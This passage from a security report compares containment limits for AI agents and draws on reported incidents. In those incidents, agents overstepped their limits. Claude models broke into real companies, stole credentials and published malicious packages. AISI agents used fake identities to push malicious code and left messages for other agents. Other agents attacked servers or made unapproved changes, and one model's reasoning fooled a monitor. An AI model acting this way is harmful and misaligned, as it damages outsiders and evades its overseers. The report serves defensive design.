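OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six break-ins were at the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

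The tests took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The statement in the prompt was the only network limit.

That sentence may have made matters worse. When Claude found a real company's website, it had already been told that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. The prompt also did not list which systems were off limits.

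| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to enter its database | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated and continued |
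| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic suggested that its newer models might respond better to evidence that a target was real, but its later tests weaken that idea. Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes with altered evidence. The research model continued its attack in most of these reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck.

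Mythos 5 behaved much the same when there was clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

Anthropic also said in July that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks they interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue. In either case, a working network block would have protected the organisations.

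The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found it in August, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario and says the company had fixed the problem before the first disclosure. Anthropic, however, describes a different fictional scenario in each of its July incidents. The two companies may be using "scenario" differently, but the discrepancy matters for judging how widespread the mistake was.

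Process isolation played little part in the breaches because Claude had an open route to the internet and didn't need to escape from anything. The test machines were separate from Anthropic's sensitive systems and customer data, which left the company with little at risk but did not protect outsiders. An agent with hacking skills and an open network can find valuable things outside its test environment, a risk developers often overlook when the environment itself contains nothing worth stealing.

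The victims' own limits were weak in places. Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. In the Mythos 5 incident, the package registry's automatic security checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, which limited its spread, but 15 systems had already run it.

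### Anthropic's later controls

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.

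Testers are supposed to verify this setup before every evaluation. Simply trying to open a public website from the test machine would probably have exposed the mistake behind the July incidents. Before a series of tests begins, the model should also try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends phrasing boundaries in the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may turn out to be false.

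Anthropic built a monitor for its own tests that blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, it had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. That delay helps explain why a January incident went unnoticed until August.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. The automatic approver in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three July incidents. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. This miss supports the design of Claude Code's approver, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations. It also suggests that developers shouldn't rely on chain-of-thought monitoring alone.

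### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It tested seven models on two simulated networks, in virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). Many of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the count of 19 overstates the number of separate attacks.

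In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept the change, and contacted real people directly. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately found a shared place to communicate, this time on the public internet.

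A human maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which contained it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance. No technical barrier at AISI would have reliably stopped a more capable agent from doing the same.

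The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. This is limited evidence for virtual machines, because the agents already had an open internet connection and so had little reason to attack the hypervisor.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, after a general monitoring system flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Within an hour of the alert, they found the malicious code change, ended all the runs and isolated the machines. That was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July. But the behaviour had begun three days before AISI discovered it, and AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions as the test ran. This alert might not have gone off if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

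Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had left the network open and turned off the models' cybersecurity filters. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It now plans to add them to its simulated networks and require a specific justification for any internet access.

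### The Medicare and wiki incidents

Two further incidents involved OpenAI's agents. In June, an agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor. In the other incident, agents posted material on wikis.

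An agent can break into a portal or post on a wiki only if it can send requests there, directly or through another service. The agents in both incidents therefore had wider network access than they should have had. The outcome alone doesn't show whether someone had left the network open or the agents had got around a block.

### How far these breaches resemble ordinary use

The cybersecurity tests lacked safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and standing instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the ExploitGym task. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three July incidents. Most deployed agents are also not instructed to break into systems.

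A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but it may not be enough when agents can share discoveries. As a rough estimate, it would have cut the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face to about seven, but it took only one agent to find the 14 exposed credentials, and hundreds then benefited from the access that followed.

Impossible tasks made the agents' behaviour worse. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. In AISI's tests, some prompts misled the agents into believing they had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

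Ordinary tasks can be impossible too. In May, OpenAI asked an agent in training to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried unsuccessfully to reach them by attacking the package server. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, and missing files are a common problem in offices.

These incidents also give a skewed picture of how often limits work, because successful breaches get long public reports and refused connections are usually only logged. OpenAI's refusal of direct internet access and Hugging Face's narrow token are on record mainly because other routes succeeded and investigators reconstructed the whole attack. When Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations it had run in its own sandbox tools, it found configuration mistakes but no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

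Some breaches also go undetected. Anthropic missed one in its first review, and at least two of the organisations its models attacked hadn't noticed. The public record therefore can't provide a failure rate for any of the five limits. It is more useful for tracing how agents got past them.

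## Comparing the five limits by the harm they prevent

A limit can work as designed and still not prevent a particular harm. AISI's virtual machines kept its agents out of the institute's other systems, but one of those agents tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. So it helps to work out which harms each limit could prevent if it never failed, before considering how limits fail.

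### Each limit on its own

In the table, a hijacked agent runs on a developer's laptop with only one of the five limits in place, set as tightly as the job allows. "Stops" means the agent can't do the harm while the limit holds. "Reduces" means the limit closes some routes to the harm or shrinks the loss. The last column is a judgement about which limit protects most against each harm.

| Harm | Tools | Files | Network | Credentials | Process isolation | Strongest limit |
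|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of private data | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Network |
| Destruction of the user's data | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Files on the laptop, credentials at remote services |
| Misuse of authority at services | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Credentials |
| Attacks on outsiders | Reduces | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | Network |
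| Takeover of the host or lasting presence | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Process isolation |

The only "stops" entry is for network limits against attacks on outsiders, because an agent can't attack a server it can't reach. OpenAI's agents got past a network block through a package server that had its own internet access, so this entry is right only if no service the agent is allowed to use has wider network access than the agent itself.

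A narrow credential alone does not earn a "stops" rating against misuse of authority, because the agent may find a broader token on the user's disk, as PocketOS's agent did. A file rule that hides the token closes this gap. Process isolation has a similar gap if a virtual machine mounts the whole home folder, because the agent can edit a startup file that later runs on the host. Adding a write limit closes that route.

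Network limits are rated "no effect" against destruction because an allowlist that let PocketOS's agent reach the test environment on the remote host would probably have let it reach the live database there too. They are also rated "no effect" against takeover because OpenAI's agent already controlled its host machine when the network controls blocked its connection.

Limiting an agent's own credentials does little to protect outsiders. Claude broke into real companies through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and the Hugging Face attackers started with other people's keys from a public dataset.

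Process isolation has no effect on four of the five harms. A virtual machine hides only the folders on the user's disk that nobody mounted, so that protection is a file limit.

Tool limits help against every harm, but only if the tools are narrow. If the agent has a shell, most entries in the tool limits column become "no effect".

### A coding agent with a production token

Suppose an agent fixes bugs in the code of an online shop. It has a shell, open internet access, the run of the developer's home folder and a token with full rights over the production database. Text in a package's documentation hijacks it. The worst outcomes would cost the company:

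- $4 million if customer records leak
- $2 million if the agent attacks other companies
- $1 million if it destroys or falsifies the database
- $0.5 million if the source code leaks
- $0.1 million if it wipes the laptop

The total is $7.6 million. The next table tightens one limit at a time and leaves the rest open.

| Limit tightened | Harms that remain possible | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
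| Tools: preset tools for reading, editing and testing replace the shell | All five, because the agent can edit the tests and the tests can run any code | $7.6 million |
| Files: access to the repository only | Theft of records and code, damage to the database, misuse of the token, attacks on outsiders, takeover through a kernel flaw | $7.5 million |
| Network: a short list of permitted services | Damage to the database and laptop, misuse of the token, takeover, leaks through permitted services | $5.6 million |
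| Network: the same, but no permitted service can pass data to a stranger | Damage to the database and laptop, misuse of the token, takeover | $1.1 million |
| Credentials: the token opens only a test copy of the database | Theft of code, loss of the laptop's files, attacks on outsiders, takeover | $2.6 million |
| Process isolation: a microVM with the home folder mounted | All except a direct takeover of the laptop | $7.6 million |

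The dollar figures are invented, but they show that the ranking depends on the network allowlist. The credential limit saves more with an ordinary allowlist, which might include a code-hosting site where anyone can open an account, while the network limit saves more with one that data can't leak through. Using both limits leaves $0.6 million at risk with the ordinary list and $0.1 million with the better one. The credential figures assume that the home folder holds no second token for the database.

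Removing limits gives a different ranking from adding them. If the same agent starts with all five limits, the better allowlist and a network filter that runs on the laptop, removing the network limit adds back $2.5 million of possible loss, and removing the credential limit adds back $1 million. Removing process isolation adds back $2.6 million, because an agent that can exploit a kernel flaw could then switch off both the file rules and the network filter. Although isolation prevents no loss when it is the only limit, the other limits may prevent little without it. Moving the filter to a separate machine would cut the $2.6 million to $0.1 million.

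None of the five limits stops the agent from writing a flaw into the shop's code, because writing that code is its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) addresses this by limiting what the agent can finish. In its example, a coding agent fixes a bug and proposes the change, but can't merge it or put it into production. If planted text leads the agent to try to disable a security test, repository rules block the change. The guide recommends judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can bring about before someone or something else must make a separate decision. Under this limit, the most the shop's agent could do by itself is propose flawed code, though the flaw could still be released if the reviewer misses it.

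### A mail assistant and a model under test

For the lawyer's mail assistant, the ranking changes. The settlement offer is in the inbox, so file limits on the laptop don't protect it. The network list has to include the mail provider, and the virtual machine doesn't affect what the provider accepts. The credential matters most, because a drafts-only token keeps the offer from going to a stranger. A tool that replies only to existing correspondents is more convenient, but it ranks second because it depends on the harness to enforce that restriction.

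Network limits still matter in some cases. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could include images from outside websites, and loading those images could send private data out. A rule about whom the agent can email therefore also needs a rule about what the mail program loads.

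A model under cyber testing is nearly the opposite case from the mail assistant. It needs a shell and hacking tools, so restricting it to narrow tools would defeat the purpose of the test. A well-designed test environment contains no private data or user credentials. Outsiders are the people most at risk, so the network limit comes first. Process isolation comes second because a skilled agent may attack the machine that enforces the network limit. OpenAI has followed this reasoning in its redesign since July.

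### The lethal trifecta

The coding agent's documentation, the database and the open internet are each fairly safe without the other two. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has all of them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

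The agent reads the attacker's instructions in untrusted content, collects private data and sends it to the attacker. Removing any one of these capabilities stops the attack. File and credential limits can block access to the private data, and network and tool limits can stop the agent from sending it. Untrusted content is harder to remove because the agent's task often requires reading it.

Willison argues for removing a capability instead of filtering out attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. In web security, a filter that catches 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade". *Prompt injection* (2025) cites Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences against planted instructions and jailbreaks. The original reports on most of those defences showed almost no successful attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more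 than 90% of the time against most of them. By 2026 the best models resisted such attacks far better, so the argument is now strongest for data that a company can't risk losing even once.

Users can assemble the trifecta without noticing, for example by connecting one tool that reads their files, another that reads public web pages and a third that posts messages, each from a different supplier. No supplier sees the combination, so none can fix it.

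The trifecta covers only theft, as Willison acknowledges, so it leaves out an agent that deletes a database. It also requires an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from August with no reported attacker, in which an assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't undo that. The user had asked for a booking and hadn't approved either change. Only a rule or a narrower permission at the booking service would have reliably prevented both changes.

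### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering something such as a file, record or setting, so the rule covers destruction as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

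Part of the inspiration came from browser security. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes a rule that Chromium's developers wrote down in 2019. Under it, they may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta applies its rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which keeps out most attackers' text. It could run in a test environment, where a hijack would expose no real data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third option suits the lawyer, who has to read mail from strangers and needs the real inbox.

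Willison liked the rule but objected to the original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

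That reply leaves outsiders unprotected. A cyber-testing agent in an empty environment can't reach anything that matters to its owner, and the rule permits it to read whatever it finds and send any request. Anthropic's agents were in roughly this position when they broke into real companies. Meta's own example of a web research assistant has the same two properties and sends requests to arbitrary addresses. The rule does not prevent such an assistant from attacking a website, though most never would.

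The rule also permits an agent to change production systems as long as it reads only trusted material. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that works at high speed with little human intervention. Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS's agent both did damage with no known attacker, so a ban on untrusted text would not have prevented it. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The trifecta and the Rule of Two are therefore better as tests for one dangerous combination than as complete designs.

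### Splitting a task into stages

A task that needs all three of Meta's properties can sometimes be split into stages that each have two or fewer. In Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's process sandbox, the stages exchange data only through a pipe, a one-way channel that the kernel provides. In their demonstration, one stage reads a private file and passes the text to another, which converts it to capital letters. The second stage never has access to the file's folder, so an attacker who takes it over gets only what came through the pipe.

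The shop's coding agent could work the same way:

1. One stage reads bug reports and package documentation. It has no network access, no database token and no write access to the code. It passes on a file name, a line number and an error code.
2. Another stage edits the code and runs the tests, using a test copy of the database and no network.
3. A final stage sends the proposed change to the code-hosting service. It runs a fixed script and doesn't consult a model.

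Planted documentation could still send the editing stage to the wrong file. It couldn't make that stage upload anything, because the first stage passes on only a file name and two numbers, which leave little room for instructions. If the first stage passed on a free-text summary instead, the summary might include the attacker's instructions, and the model in the editing stage might follow them. Anthropic warns of a related mistake, in which an agent trusts a helper's report more than raw web content because the report came from within the same system.

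Wang and Zheng also leave the developer to divide the task sensibly, which is probably the bigger obstacle. If the editing stage needs another page of documentation, the developer must have already planned a way for it to request one. A developer who avoids that work by giving the stage web access restores the dangerous combination.

Meta describes a version that needs only one session. An agent can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. Anything hostile it has read is still in its prompt, so it may give bad answers or damage those systems, but it can't send their data out.

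### Which limit to set first

Published advice differs on where to start, partly because its authors have different agents in mind.

Willison makes the best case for starting with the network. Of the trifecta's three capabilities, outside communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Anthropic adds that in two of its most instructive failures, the phishing exercise and the leak from Claude Cowork, data left by a permitted route. The main objections are that an agent can destroy a project without contacting an outside address, and that lists of permitted addresses go out of date. Salesforce's list of trusted image sources, for instance, still included a domain whose registration had expired. Willison recounts how researchers bought that domain and used it to show that Salesforce's agent could leak customer data.

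In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom put more weight on an agent's privileges, which they argue "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests. Narrower credentials would limit the loss wherever the agent runs, but they wouldn't protect the files on a laptop or a stranger's server. The agencies also count write access to files as a privilege, so their advice only partly supports putting credentials ahead of the other limits.

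*Airlock*, by Abdollahi and colleagues, argues for isolation on the grounds that everything enforced on the agent's machine depends on it. This argument is most persuasive for agents that can find kernel flaws. Anthropic's advice to contain agents "at the environment layer first" is broader, because its environment layer includes file boundaries and network controls as well as virtual machines. Isolation in the narrow sense has a serious weakness as a starting point, because the mail assistant can leak the settlement offer from inside a perfect virtual machine.

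Narrow tools restrict an agent before it acts, and they can help with all five harms. Pirch and colleagues recommend them, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to allow only approved tools, in versions they check regularly. These checks matter because, as OpenAI notes, an update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data. Narrow tools are probably the best place to start for a billing agent with three tools, but they are one of the worst for a coding agent, since OpenAI also points out that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

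OpenAI says that "No single control layer can determine that an action is safe." Its example is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, so every technical check may pass. But renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. OpenAI therefore recommends several layers, with each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, such as a payment cap in the payment system. The six agencies also recommend overlapping layers.

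This is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but a developer with one free afternoon also needs to know what to do first. Layers can also share a weakness. Two limits that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time only if their failures are independent. OpenAI's agents used the same package server to exchange messages, gain administrator rights and reach the internet, so one weak component undermined several limits.

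Willison doubts redundancy more broadly. The Economist had suggested that AI developers should overbuild, as Victorian engineers did when they couldn't trust their iron. Willison replied that an attacker, unlike faulty iron, will look for the 1% of cases that get through. This objection applies well to a stack of filters that all rely on a model's judgement, but less well to a combination such as a narrow token and a network block, because the same cleverly worded text won't defeat both.

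### METR's incidents as a check

The cases behind these rankings are mostly famous failures, so it is worth comparing them with a collection that someone else chose. METR began its list of 44 incidents for a risk assessment in February and March 2026, before the summer's breaches. It drew on three sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Public documents, which METR searched with an agent | 24 |
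| Companies in the assessment, which shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR's own tests produced more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating, and it picked the most interesting ones after a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half the collection comes from Anthropic, which probably reflects how much the company publishes more than how its models behave.

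The collection covers only agents that knowingly acted against their user's intention. That excludes the GitHub leak and the phishing exercise, where the agents followed instructions, and mistakes such as deleting the wrong home folder. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The collection can't be used to test a ranking for hijacked agents, but it is a useful comparison for cases where agents overstepped on their own.

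METR's review of 44 incidents suggests that the summer's breaches were extreme. METR grades how far each agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived, using four tiers based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier. Five agents took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely, but none effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. An agent that cheats on a coding test and leaves a full log calls for much less containment than hundreds of agents that share ways into another company's servers.

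However, the grades don't measure damage, and METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Public cases are also more likely to involve harms that people notice, such as deletion, than theft. File and credential limits therefore probably look more important, relative to network limits, than they are.

### The missing experiment

A direct comparison would run the same attacks against the same agent and change one limit at a time. Studies of individual limits don't do this. Lan and colleagues compared network controls with warnings in the prompt, and Santos-Grueiro compared ways of granting and revoking permissions. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on the Sandlock sandbox, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and it enforced its rules in all ten. The checks didn't measure how much harm those rules would prevent in real use.

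The basic experiment would need six setups, one with all five limits and five that each leave out a different one. Running 100 attack scenarios five times in each setup would take 3,000 runs, far fewer than the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed after the July breaches.

Removing limits one at a time could still give misleading results. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a file rule or a network rule would each have been enough to protect the credentials. With both in place, removing either one would leave the credentials protected, so both rules would appear useless. Adding each rule alone to an unprotected agent would show that either one stops the theft. Testers would therefore need to test both removing and adding each limit, or try all 32 combinations of the five limits, which would take 16,000 runs at 500 per combination.

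The attacks would also have to adapt to each setup. An agent that finds the network closed might look for a token with broader permissions instead, and a fixed script of attacks wouldn't reveal that.

### What each limit costs in usefulness

A limit that prevents a lot of harm may still be a poor choice if it also prevents most of the agent's work. The available measurements come from different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of how the limits compare in the work they prevent.

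Network allowlists, staged file changes and process sandboxes all hindered agents little in tests, although a short list of allowed sites would hinder a research assistant far more. PORTICO's temporary permissions reduced task completion more, and planning every tool call in advance reduced it most. Coarse credential limits, such as a token that opens only the test database, probably reduce it much less than either of these, but none of these studies measured them separately.

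The burden of isolation also depends on who uses the agent. Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. A programmer can judge some shell commands and may resent a sealed virtual machine. An office worker who can't read the commands gains little from being asked about them.

The six agencies take the most cautious view of this trade-off, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a simpler process would do the job. Anthropic argues that organisations lose more by not using agents as agents become able to do the work of a whole team. OpenAI warns that controls which make ordinary work difficult can push people towards tools that nobody supervises. A company that follows the agencies' advice therefore needs to check whether its staff are using agents anyway.
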